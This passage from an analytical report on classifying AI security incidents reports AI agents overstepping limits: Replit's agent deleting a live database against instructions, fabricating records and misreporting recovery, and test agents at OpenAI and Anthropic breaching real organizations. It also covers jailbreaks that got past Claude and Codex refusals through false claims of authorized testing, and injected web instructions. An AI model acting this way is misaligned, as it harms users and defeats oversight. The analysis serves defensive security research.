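Krebs on Security, by contrast, describes the attackers as tricking the assistant. The incident's classification depends on which account is right. If Meta is right, changing an email address was part of the assistant's job, and the software behind it should have blocked this change. The incident would then count only as a system weakness, specifically a permission failure, because an ordinary web form with the same missing check would have failed in the same way.

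Meta has an interest in this explanation, since it is easier to fix a bug than to guarantee that nobody will mislead its chatbot again. And if a human employee had changed the address for a stranger, most people would say that the stranger had deceived him. But the reported requests were close to what a real customer would ask for, and nothing in them seems to have overridden Meta's instructions to the model. The available evidence therefore better supports classifying the incident as a system weakness alone, though a compiler who had read only the first news reports would probably have classified it as manipulation.

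The choice matters a great deal when counting victims instead of incidents, because there were about five times as many hijacked accounts as Cline downloads.

### Jailbreaks used to attack somebody else

In other cases, attackers manipulated a model and then used it to break into organizations that had no connection to the model.

Anthropic reported the best-known example in November 2025. State-sponsored hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, by pretending to be a legitimate security firm. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the agent then carried out 80–90% of an espionage campaign, mostly by itself, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. These were the targets, and some may not have been breached.

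Attackers used a similar story between December 2025 and January 2026 to steal data from Mexican government agencies. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* mentions that they claimed to be looking for flaws to earn a bug bounty.

SlashGear mainly describes a man with almost no hacking ability who broke into at least 14 companies. The malware research group OALABS obtained his working folder, which held logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and published its findings in June 2026. Claude refused his requests nine times and Codex once, but he got around the refusals by claiming to be running an authorized security exercise. Claude then found exposed services on the companies' machines, wrote code to exploit known flaws, and extracted files. There is no evidence that he made any money. One machine had a wallet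 with about $4 million in bitcoin, but the file with the keys was encrypted.

In all three cases, the attackers claimed to be doing legitimate security work. The models could not reliably check this, and real security testers make the same requests every day.

Whether to count these cases depends on whose system the count covers. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues include GTG-1002 and classify both it and the Chevrolet chatbot incident as cases in which the attacker overrode the model's core directives. The shared classification is reasonable because both involved prompt manipulation.

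A count of breaches of AI products would exclude the case, because the stolen data came from other organizations' servers. Spain's data protection authority made a similar distinction when it reported its first data breach attributed to an AI agent acting on its own. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the agent logged into a company's network, found a flaw in an application, changed personal data and accessed invoices. The authority's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioned that the use of a particular model does not mean that the model or its provider was compromised. He added that the information so far came only from the affected company.

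Under the two tests, the amateur's attacks plausibly count as both manipulation and weakness. He probably could not have broken into 14 companies without the jailbroken models, and the models could not have done it without unpatched flaws in the companies' systems. However, the manipulated product belonged to one company, while the flaws were in the systems of 14 others. It is harder to say whether manipulation was necessary for GTG-1002, since state-sponsored hackers can also attack by hand.

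Even people who agree to include such cases in an incident list may count them differently. The OALABS case counts as one incident in a list of jailbreaks, 14 in a list of breached companies, and none in a list of compromised AI products. A few such cases could account for most of the incidents in a short list. They are also of little use to a business that wants to know how its own AI assistant might fail. Both are good reasons to report them separately.

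### Attempts on the open web

There are few confirmed cases, but attempts are easy to find. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on public websites. The search used Common Crawl, an independent archive that stores 2–3 billion pages from the English-speaking web each month.

Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the page it was on, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

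Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as invisible instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Others were instructions to recommend a business, add context to a summary, or leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the assistant delete the user's files. Google's example of data theft was a website author's experiment, and Google considered its deletion example unlikely to work.

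Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages, so the category could have grown from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The increase also may not reflect more attackers, since one person can put the same text on many pages.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for the same kind of text in its own data and described twelve cases. The pages contained instructions for AI agents, such as to buy running shoes, send $5,000 to a PayPal account, rate a job applicant as extremely qualified, or print the word "cabbage" five million times.

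Unit 42 rates three of the twelve cases as critical and five as high in severity, but it bases these ratings on what the attacker intended, not on what happened. One of the critical cases is a hidden instruction on a website for AI agents to delete their database, which would cause serious damage only if an agent with the right access obeyed it. Across all of Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%).

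Outside the twelve, Unit 42 describes a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained hidden instructions telling AI ad reviewers to approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass", but says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. It also found a page with 24 separate injection attempts, so a count of injected prompts can be much higher than a count of pages.

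Neither Google nor Unit 42 measured whether any AI system obeyed the instructions. Measuring that would require records from the products that read the pages, showing whether an agent visited, followed the text, and had the access to do harm. Without such records, the 32% cannot be treated as a growth rate for incidents, and the twelve cases do not add to the number of confirmed victims.

The searches could also miss successful attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the message that emptied Grok's wallet was a post on X. Attacks can also arrive by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant.

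Some attempts look like organized crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. Other attempts come from established companies. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

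### The cases compared

The last three rows list the jailbreaks that attackers used against other organizations. The dates for GTG-1002 and the 14 companies are when the reports were published, and the date for Mexico is when the breach happened.

| Date | Target | What the text achieved | Weakness outside the model | Known loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bing Chat | Revealed the system prompt | None needed | Internal instructions | Manipulation alone, if it counts |
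| 2023 | Chevrolet dealership's chatbot | "Sold" a car for $1 | None needed | No recorded sale; vendor withdrew the chatbot | Manipulation alone, if it counts |
| Late 2024 | Freysa | Released the prize money | None; the game required the agent to control the money | A prize, as the rules allowed | Not an incident |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q extension | Nothing, because the code failed to run | GitHub token with too broad a scope | No changes to customers' systems, according to AWS | Weakness alone |
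| February 2026 | Cline | Probably led to the theft of a publishing token | Command-line access, shared cache, token left active | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package; no data theft, according to Cline | Manipulation plus weakness |
| May 2026 | Grok's Bankr wallet | Produced a payment order | Bot accepted a public post as authority to pay | About $150,000, of which 80% came back | Manipulation plus weakness |
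| May–June 2026 | Meta's support assistant | Linked attackers' email addresses to accounts | Missing check on the email address | Probably 20,225 hijacked accounts | Weakness alone on Meta's account; disputed |
| November 2025 | GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets | Got Claude Code to run most of the campaign | In the targets' own systems | Unclear | Separate group |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Mexican government agencies | Got an AI tool to help with the theft | In the agencies' own systems | Government data | Separate group |
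| June 2026 | At least 14 companies | Got Claude Code and Codex to help break in | Exposed services with known flaws | Stolen files; no known profit | Separate group |

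## Incidents in which nobody manipulated the model

The Amazon Q and Instagram cases could both be mistaken for prompt manipulation. In the cases below, misleading text played no known part in what went wrong. It is harder to decide which of them count as incidents, and whether AI had much to do with them.

### Integration failures

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. Later that week, OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, a free library that ChatGPT used to reach its cache, where it kept copies of user information to avoid searching its main database for every request. The library reused each connection for one request after another. If the server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually produced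 an error, but if the leftover reply was the type of data that the next request expected, ChatGPT accepted it and could show it to the wrong person.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in canceled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page. It did not say how many people were affected, and the 1.2% does not cover people whose chat titles were exposed, so the number of victims is unknown.

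In this incident, customers' data reached the wrong people without any attacker being involved. Even a model that resisted every jailbreak would not have prevented it. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software send requests to many language models, and some AI agent frameworks depend on it. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public registry from which developers download Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appear to have searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server.

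In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, so its build system ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, and could read the long-lived publishing credentials. The attackers then uploaded their own releases directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

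Cline had a similar weakness, since an outsider could get from a routine job to the credentials for publishing releases. The attackers got into the routine job at LiteLLM through a doctored software package, while at Cline they probably used a title containing injected instructions. Separating the routine jobs from publishing would have protected both companies, but only Cline's incident would belong in a count of prompt manipulation.

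Sources give conflicting figures for the size of the LiteLLM incident. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the packages were online for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives a matching count of 46,996 downloads, but over 46 minutes. LiteLLM also says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. However, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.

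FutureSearch's figures work out to about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 780. These rates are fairly close, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about how long the packages were available. PyPI's figures are probably better because it carried out the quarantine, but none of these accounts explains the difference. Three hours is a fair rounding of the time PyPI gives, but it does not match the count of 47,000 downloads.

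Help Net Security also writes that the package came with an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. LiteLLM and PyPI describe code that steals credentials, and neither mentions a bot. An analyst who relied only on the news article might therefore record the incident as an attack carried out by AI.

Neither download count is a count of victims. One altered version ran its malicious code during installation, while the other did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 downloads of the version that ran its code during installation as the same number of compromised environments, which is probably too high for the same reason as in Cline's case. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs) were safe. None of these sources says how many credentials were stolen.

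### Permission failures

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act inside another without a password.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

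Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used them from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, and searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The intruder also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

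One victim, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare then searched that text and found 104 tokens for its own services. Customers sometimes paste such tokens into support requests, so poor data handling made a permission failure worse. Cloudflare replaced the tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

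The intruder used valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. Customers could probably have stopped much of the theft by accepting Drift's tokens only from those addresses. Cloudflare recommends restrictions of this kind, along with giving outside applications only the access they need.

Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder first entered Salesloft's GitHub account. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not done so. In a later summary, Salesloft said the intruder used personal access tokens, which are credentials tied to a GitHub user, but did not explain where they came from. If an employee had left them in a shared file, an analyst could reasonably add another data-handling failure, but the incident would still involve only weaknesses in the surrounding system,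 because no published account describes anyone manipulating the chatbot.

Applicants on McHire, the hiring platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, chat with a bot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers examined the platform after reading complaints about Olivia's nonsensical answers. They first tried prompt injection, which failed. They then found that the administration page accepted "123456" as both the user name and the password, according to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. Once logged in, they could open any applicant's chat because an internal interface did not check whether they were allowed to see it.

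The two faults gave the researchers access to 64 million records. The researchers call these job applications, while Paradox.ai calls them chat interactions. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the researchers viewed information about only five people, and that the company fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it on June 30.

It seems that nobody else got in this way. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Paradox.ai as "confident, based on our records" that no other outsider used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. Outsiders cannot check those records. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* also reports that malware had leaked developers' credentials and contributed to the breach. The researchers did not need those credentials, because the default password and the missing check were enough. But a thief with a developer's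 password might have got in another way, and Paradox.ai's statement about the test account would not rule that out.

On the available evidence, McHire is a demonstration under the definition used here, but the Identity Theft Resource Center calls it a data breach. A list ranked by exposed records could put it far above the ChatGPT bug, which showed real people's data to strangers.

### Data-handling failures

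In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. Wiz described the database that month in *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database*. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

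The missing password was a permission failure, like the one in incident 6 of the invented set. DeepSeek had also stored chats and secret keys in its logs as readable text, a data-handling failure that made the open database much more dangerous. The incident is classed as weakness alone, whichever fault an analyst emphasizes.

If only Wiz found the database, the case is a demonstration, like McHire, rather than an incident. But Wiz's technology chief told Reuters that the database was so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first, and DeepSeek is not known to have published access records that would show whether anyone else found it. "Exposure with no confirmed theft" is therefore more accurate than "breach" or "no harm".

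In 2023, Samsung employees gave company data to ChatGPT while using it for work. The Economist Korea reported that staff in the semiconductor division entered source code on two occasions, and that another employee used the chatbot to turn a recorded meeting into minutes. The division had recently given them permission to use it. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had then banned such tools on company devices.

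Samsung lost control of confidential material, including code, because its employees sent it to OpenAI through ChatGPT. ChatGPT worked as intended, and nobody broke into it. There is no public evidence that the code went further than OpenAI. The case belongs in a list of leaks caused by employees' use of AI rather than a count of breached AI products, because the data-handling failure was Samsung's.

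### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production (live) database. According to Help Net Security, it had explicit instructions to change nothing. It also made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized on X and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

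Nobody manipulated the agent in the Replit incident, so under the two tests it counts only as a weakness in the surrounding system. That is misleading because it groups the incident with the ChatGPT caching bug, in which the model did nothing wrong. Grouping it with prompt injection as a model failure would be worse, because no attacker had given the agent any text.

It makes more sense to put these cases in their own class and ask whether the harm would have happened if the model had followed its operator's instructions, and whether it would have happened if the access rights and settings around the model had been right. At Replit, the answer to both questions is no. The agent would have left the database alone if it had followed instructions, and it could not have deleted the database without delete access. The cause is therefore both model behavior and a permission failure, a typical example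 of what OWASP calls excessive agency.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP uses the Replit case to argue that companies should not leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams. An attacker who injected a prompt could have used the same permission that let the agent delete the database by mistake. That is a good reason for the same people to fix both problems, but a count of causes should still separate them, because a model trained to ignore every injected instruction might delete a database by mistake.

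The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 11–13, 2026 is harder to classify. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring worked.

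Here, "no attacker" means that no human intended the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the agents to hack, but only within the test, so attacking a real company was model behavior that exceeded their authority. The agents got out through shared infrastructure, so the attack also required a weakness in the system around the models, and the best code is again "both".

If some of the 700 agents joined only because messages from other agents urged them to, an analyst could argue that the agents had manipulated one another. Showing this would require evidence that a particular agent would otherwise have stayed out. Even then, including such a case in the count would be confusing, because most readers assume the count is about human attackers.

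Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30, 2026. Three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems.

The right code for each breach depends on the model's instructions and what the model could see. If a model was instructed to attack a practice target but a wrong setting connected it to a real one that looked the same, misconfiguration alone explains the breach, because the model did what its operator asked. If the model had clear signs that the target was real and carried on anyway, its behavior was also a cause. The three breaches could need different codes, and assigning them would require the records of each test, because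 "misconfigured" means only that the setup was at fault.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests and didn't involve products that customers were using, so they don't count toward the share this report examines, however they are classified. The Replit agent was a product in ordinary use, so a count of causes should include the Replit incident, but in a third category alongside prompt manipulation and weaknesses in the surrounding system.

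### Which of these are AI incidents

Apart from the cases involving agents, most of these failures could have happened in any cloud product. In an online shop, the redis-py bug could have shown one customer another's address. The group that altered LiteLLM's package also altered telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, which PyPI took longer to quarantine (3 hours and 42 minutes). Any service connected to Salesforce can have its tokens stolen, and a job site can use the password "123456" whether or not it has a chatbot.

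News coverage tends to mention the AI anyway. Krebs on Security (2025) describes Drift as the technology behind an AI chatbot on many corporate websites, and The Hacker News calls it an AI chat agent. Both descriptions are accurate, but a volunteer who searches news reports for "AI" and "breach" will find the Drift thefts and may miss an identical theft from a company that sells calendar software. Salesloft reported that the breach did not affect its other AI agents, which researched customers and wrote sales emails.

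One could therefore restrict "AI incident" to cases that could not have happened the same way in ordinary software. This is reasonable for a company that wants to know how much risk using AI would add, because it already has databases, passwords and third-party packages. But the rule is bad for measuring what share of incidents involve prompt manipulation. Ordinary software could usually have the same faults that are unrelated to the model, so the rule excludes most weaknesses in the surrounding system from the count.

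The seven clearest incidents so far show the size of the effect: Cline, Grok's wallet, Amazon Q, Meta's support assistant, the ChatGPT bug, LiteLLM and Drift. On the most likely accounts, manipulation was necessary in two of the seven (29%), Cline and Grok's wallet. The restrictive rule would remove the other five, because a stolen build token or an unchecked email address would cause the same trouble elsewhere. Manipulation's share would then be 100%. These incidents are examples and not a random sample, so neither percentage is an estimate of the real share.

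The opposite rule, which counts any incident at a company that sells or uses AI, is too broad. Almost every large company now uses AI somewhere, so the theft of a payroll file could count as an AI incident just because the company also runs a support chatbot.

An intermediate rule is to count an incident if the failure was in any component of an LLM product, including its login page, connections, logs and third-party code. The ChatGPT bug and the Drift thefts qualify, as does the LiteLLM compromise wherever an AI product installed the altered package. Samsung's leak does not qualify, because nothing in ChatGPT failed.

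This rule still includes incidents that have little to do with AI, but it fits the question of how AI products fail. Including them also makes sense because an ordinary fault can do unusual harm in an AI product. People write private things to chatbots, and a program like LiteLLM may run on machines that hold credentials for several services. If a separate field recorded whether the same incident could have happened without a model, readers could apply the restrictive rule themselves.

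| Date | Target | What happened | Weakness outside the model | Known loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | The cache returned other users' data | Bug in redis-py; no effective check on whose data came back | Chat titles; possibly payment details of 1.2% of Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window | Weakness alone (integration) |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM | Attackers published two versions that stole credentials | Unfixed scanner version, shared build environment, long-lived credentials | 46,996 to more than 119,000 downloads; unknown number of stolen credentials | Weakness alone (integration) |
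| August 2025 | Salesloft Drift's customers | An intruder used stolen tokens to export data | Tokens that worked from any address; way into GitHub unexplained | Data from potentially more than 700 organizations | Weakness alone (permission) |
| June 2025 | McHire | Researchers logged in with "123456" | Default password, missing access check | Researchers viewed five candidates' information, with 64 million records in reach | Demonstration |
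| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Researchers found an open database | No password; chats and keys in readable logs | No confirmed theft | Demonstration, unless others got in |
| 2023 | Samsung | Employees entered source code into ChatGPT | Confidential data sent to an outside service | Code and meeting content sent to OpenAI | Data-handling failure at Samsung; not a breach of ChatGPT |
| July 2025 | Replit customer's database | A coding agent deleted it against instructions | Agent had the power to change live data | Deleted records, although it was possible to restore them | No attacker: model behavior and permission |
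| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents broke in during a test | Shared infrastructure that undermined isolation | Compromised systems at both companies | No human attacker: both causes; not a deployed product |
| From April 2026 | Three organizations | Anthropic's models broke in during tests | Misconfigured evaluations | Three breaches; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | No human attacker: misconfiguration, perhaps also model behavior; not a deployed product |

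## What vulnerability databases record about AI software

The cases so far come from news reports, researchers and company statements. Vulnerability databases have many more entries in a standard format, which makes it easier to calculate a percentage, but the databases list flaws rather than incidents, and only flaws that fit their rules.

### How a flaw gets a number and a type

People who find a flaw in software usually report it to the company that makes it. Many of these companies are CVE Numbering Authorities, organizations that may issue CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the most suitable scope, often the maker, the first chance to issue a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not reply within 72 hours, a body higher up in the CVE Program decides whether the flaw qualifies.

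The published record must name at least one affected product, identify the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source about it. The type should come from CWE, which has hundreds of entries. CWE-94, for example, is code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code.

This works well for a flaw in a software library. For example, version 2.3 might mishandle file names, version 2.4 fixes the problem, and everyone who has 2.3 needs to update. A record is harder to write when someone gets a hosted chatbot to ignore its instructions, because the operator may change the model without telling anyone, the same words may fail the next day, and customers have nothing to install.

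Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority may not refuse to give a vulnerability a CVE number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud, and a vulnerability can get a number even if no fix exists. CVE records also have a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, got a number although Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

Other rules make a record less likely. Authorities should not normally treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defense as a vulnerability, unless the defense is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. An authority could reasonably apply this rule to many jailbreaks, since few people claim that safety training is perfect. The rules also recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other parties need to act. An operator that has already fixed its own server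 may decide that neither condition applies.

The dispute between Thacker and Miessler over root causes also affects the number of records. Suppose a thousand applications use the same model and are all vulnerable to the same injection. The rules require a separate record for each application known to be vulnerable if developers could have used the model securely, but a single record for all thousand if there is no secure way to use it.

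People involved in the CVE program tend to look for the fault in the application. Minutes of a CVE Board meeting describe a working group's draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The group thinks most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behavior, including its susceptibility to adversarial input, is not a vulnerability under CVE's definition and that application developers must deal with it. This position benefits NVIDIA because it publishes models itself.

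However, CVE also misses many weaknesses outside the model, because each entry describes a flaw in a product. The thieves who used Drift's tokens did not need a product flaw, DeepSeek left its own database open, and Samsung's employees pasted code into a chatbot that worked as intended. CVE mostly leaves out such permission and data-handling failures inside one organization. It is best at recording integration failures in published software, so its bias is not only against prompt manipulation.

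### The GitHub advisory study

GitHub keeps a database of security advisories about open-source packages, usually with CWE types attached. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295, covering 133 packages. About 80% of the flaws had a fix when the researchers collected the data.

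A keyword can appear in an advisory about something else, so the researchers also reviewed what each package does. They judged that 84 packages (226 advisories) existed mainly to run or connect LLMs. Another 16 (34 advisories) were general tools that LLM products often use, such as vector databases. The remaining 33 packages (35 advisories) had little to do with LLMs.

The researchers left out those 35 advisories and drew a random sample of 100 from the other 260. Two of them independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories in OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement as measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

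They also counted the CWE types that the advisories already had:

| Weakness type | All 295 advisories | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | 8 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | 11 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 | 9 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | 9 |
| Number of different types | 99 | 55 |

In command injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a command that the program sends to another component. Deserialization turns stored data back into objects that a program can use, and it is unsafe if a tampered file can run code when it is loaded. Both weaknesses are old, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to LLM systems.

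The results differ under the OWASP categories, where supply chain risks appear in 44 of the 100 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The supply chain count is less informative than it looks, because a flaw in a package that other developers install is almost by definition a supply chain risk to them.

Of the 18 prompt injections, ten also involve excessive agency and ten involve improper handling of the model's output, with seven involving both. At least 13 therefore combine manipulation with a fault in the surrounding software, and at most five could be manipulation alone. This fits the pattern in the Cline and Grok wallet cases, although the database entries record flaws rather than incidents.

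### Whether the labels hide prompt injection

A researcher who counts CWE types can find only the types that someone chose from the CWE list. If analysts file prompt injections under older labels, the researcher will find no new type of weakness, however often people manipulate models.

Shifat and colleagues illustrate the problem with an advisory about spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text analysis. The package builds prompts by filling in the blanks in text templates. The software that fills them in can also execute expressions written in the template, so anyone who controls a template can run code on the server. The advisory lists this flaw as CWE-94, the same type as a flaw in a calculator website that runs whatever a visitor types. A reader can't tell from that label that the attack goes through a prompt.

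It is not a very good example of model manipulation, though, because the template software can run the attacker's code before any text reaches the model, so the model may play no part. MITRE, the organization that maintains CWE, describes a better example, a library that uses a model to write database queries and displays the results in a chart. An attacker can inject a prompt that makes the library run the attacker's Python code instead of the charting code. MITRE records this as a chain from prompt injection to code injection. An analyst who recorded only the code injection would make it look like the calculator website case.

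CWE has had a label for the first step since November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. It is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, so an analyst who files a prompt injection under CWE-77 is imprecise but not wrong. In the GitHub sample, five of the prompt injection advisories had the CWE-77 label. Another four had the label for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code in a visitor's browser.

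The new label, CWE-1427, does not cover everything that people call prompt injection. MITRE warns that a different label may fit better if the prompt came from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, or if the problem is jailbreaking. This excludes some of the most important attacks, such as EchoLeak, which arrived in a stranger's email. EchoLeak's CVE entry has only general injection labels, even though CWE-1427 already existed.

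Analysts rarely use the label. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, listed 29 vulnerabilities under it in mid-November 2026. An earlier copy at GCVE, whose newest entry was from August 3, listed 19. If the GitHub sample is representative, about 47 (18%) of the 260 advisories it was drawn from involved prompt injection. Those advisories cover one database over 13 months, whereas the 29 vulnerabilities cover two years of CVE records. Some advisories have no CVE number, which may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to analysts using older labels for prompt injection.

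One entry in vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427) is probably misclassified. It describes a flaw that makes a Johnson Controls installer load an attacker's file instead of the right one, and it doesn't mention a language model. The correct type for such flaws is CWE-427, which someone may have mistyped as CWE-1427.

Other entries show that prompt injection can get a CVE number and the right label, particularly in versioned software. GCVE's copy of CVE-2024-3303 describes a flaw that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and lists exactly which versions needed an update. Another flaw, in the monitoring tool OpsTree REMS, lets a logged-in user see the hidden system prompt. It has a CVE number and a medium severity score.

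### Root causes in the LLM supply chain

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) read the reports on 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and assigned causes themselves rather than relying on the existing labels. They collected 4,157 reports on popular, active GitHub projects from CVE, GitHub, the bug bounty platform huntr and four security companies, then removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

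Two researchers independently labeled a tenth of the cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. They clarified their guidelines and reached 0.91 on another tenth before labeling the rest.

The application layer, which includes chat interfaces and agent frameworks, accounted for 50.3% of the vulnerabilities. Software for training, running and monitoring models accounted for 42.7%, and data tools such as vector databases accounted for 7.2%. The interfaces had 210 vulnerabilities, and the tools for logging and operating models had 124.

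Wang and colleagues classed 431 of the 529 (81.5%) as traditional. The largest group was path traversal (121 cases), in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. Injection into ordinary software accounted for 91 cases and faulty access control for 76.

The other 98 (18.5%) were classed as specific to LLMs, but most of these did not involve misleading a model. For example, 28 came from unsafe deserialization of model files. An attacker can plant malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a program loads the file, before the model produces any output.

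Prompt injection was the starting point in 24 cases, or 4.5% of the total. It led to code or command injection in 11, database injection in five, file manipulation in four, cross-site scripting in three, and forged requests from the server in one. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a crafted prompt could make the model write malicious Python code, which the library then ran without checking it or isolating it from the server. All 24 cases belong under manipulation plus weakness, because the researchers defined the group by software that uses a model's output without proper validation.

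The share of prompt injection could be higher in the GitHub sample (18%) than in this one (4.5%) partly because the two studies classified vulnerabilities differently and covered different periods. Wang and colleagues gave each vulnerability one root cause, while Shifat and colleagues could give an advisory several categories. The GitHub advisories are also later on the whole, from a period when more packages let models use tools. The two figures therefore don't show that prompt injection became four times as common.

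The studies suggest that the lack of a distinct LLM weakness comes partly from the software and partly from how its flaws are classified. Reading the reports reveals prompt injections that the CWE types hide, but most of the recorded flaws are still ordinary ones. The mix does seem somewhat different from that of other software. Code injection leads among the GitHub advisories, perhaps because LLM packages so often run generated code. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that in MITRE's ranking for all software, cross-site scripting comes first and code injection is in the lower half of the top ten. The two lists use different methods, so the comparison is rough.

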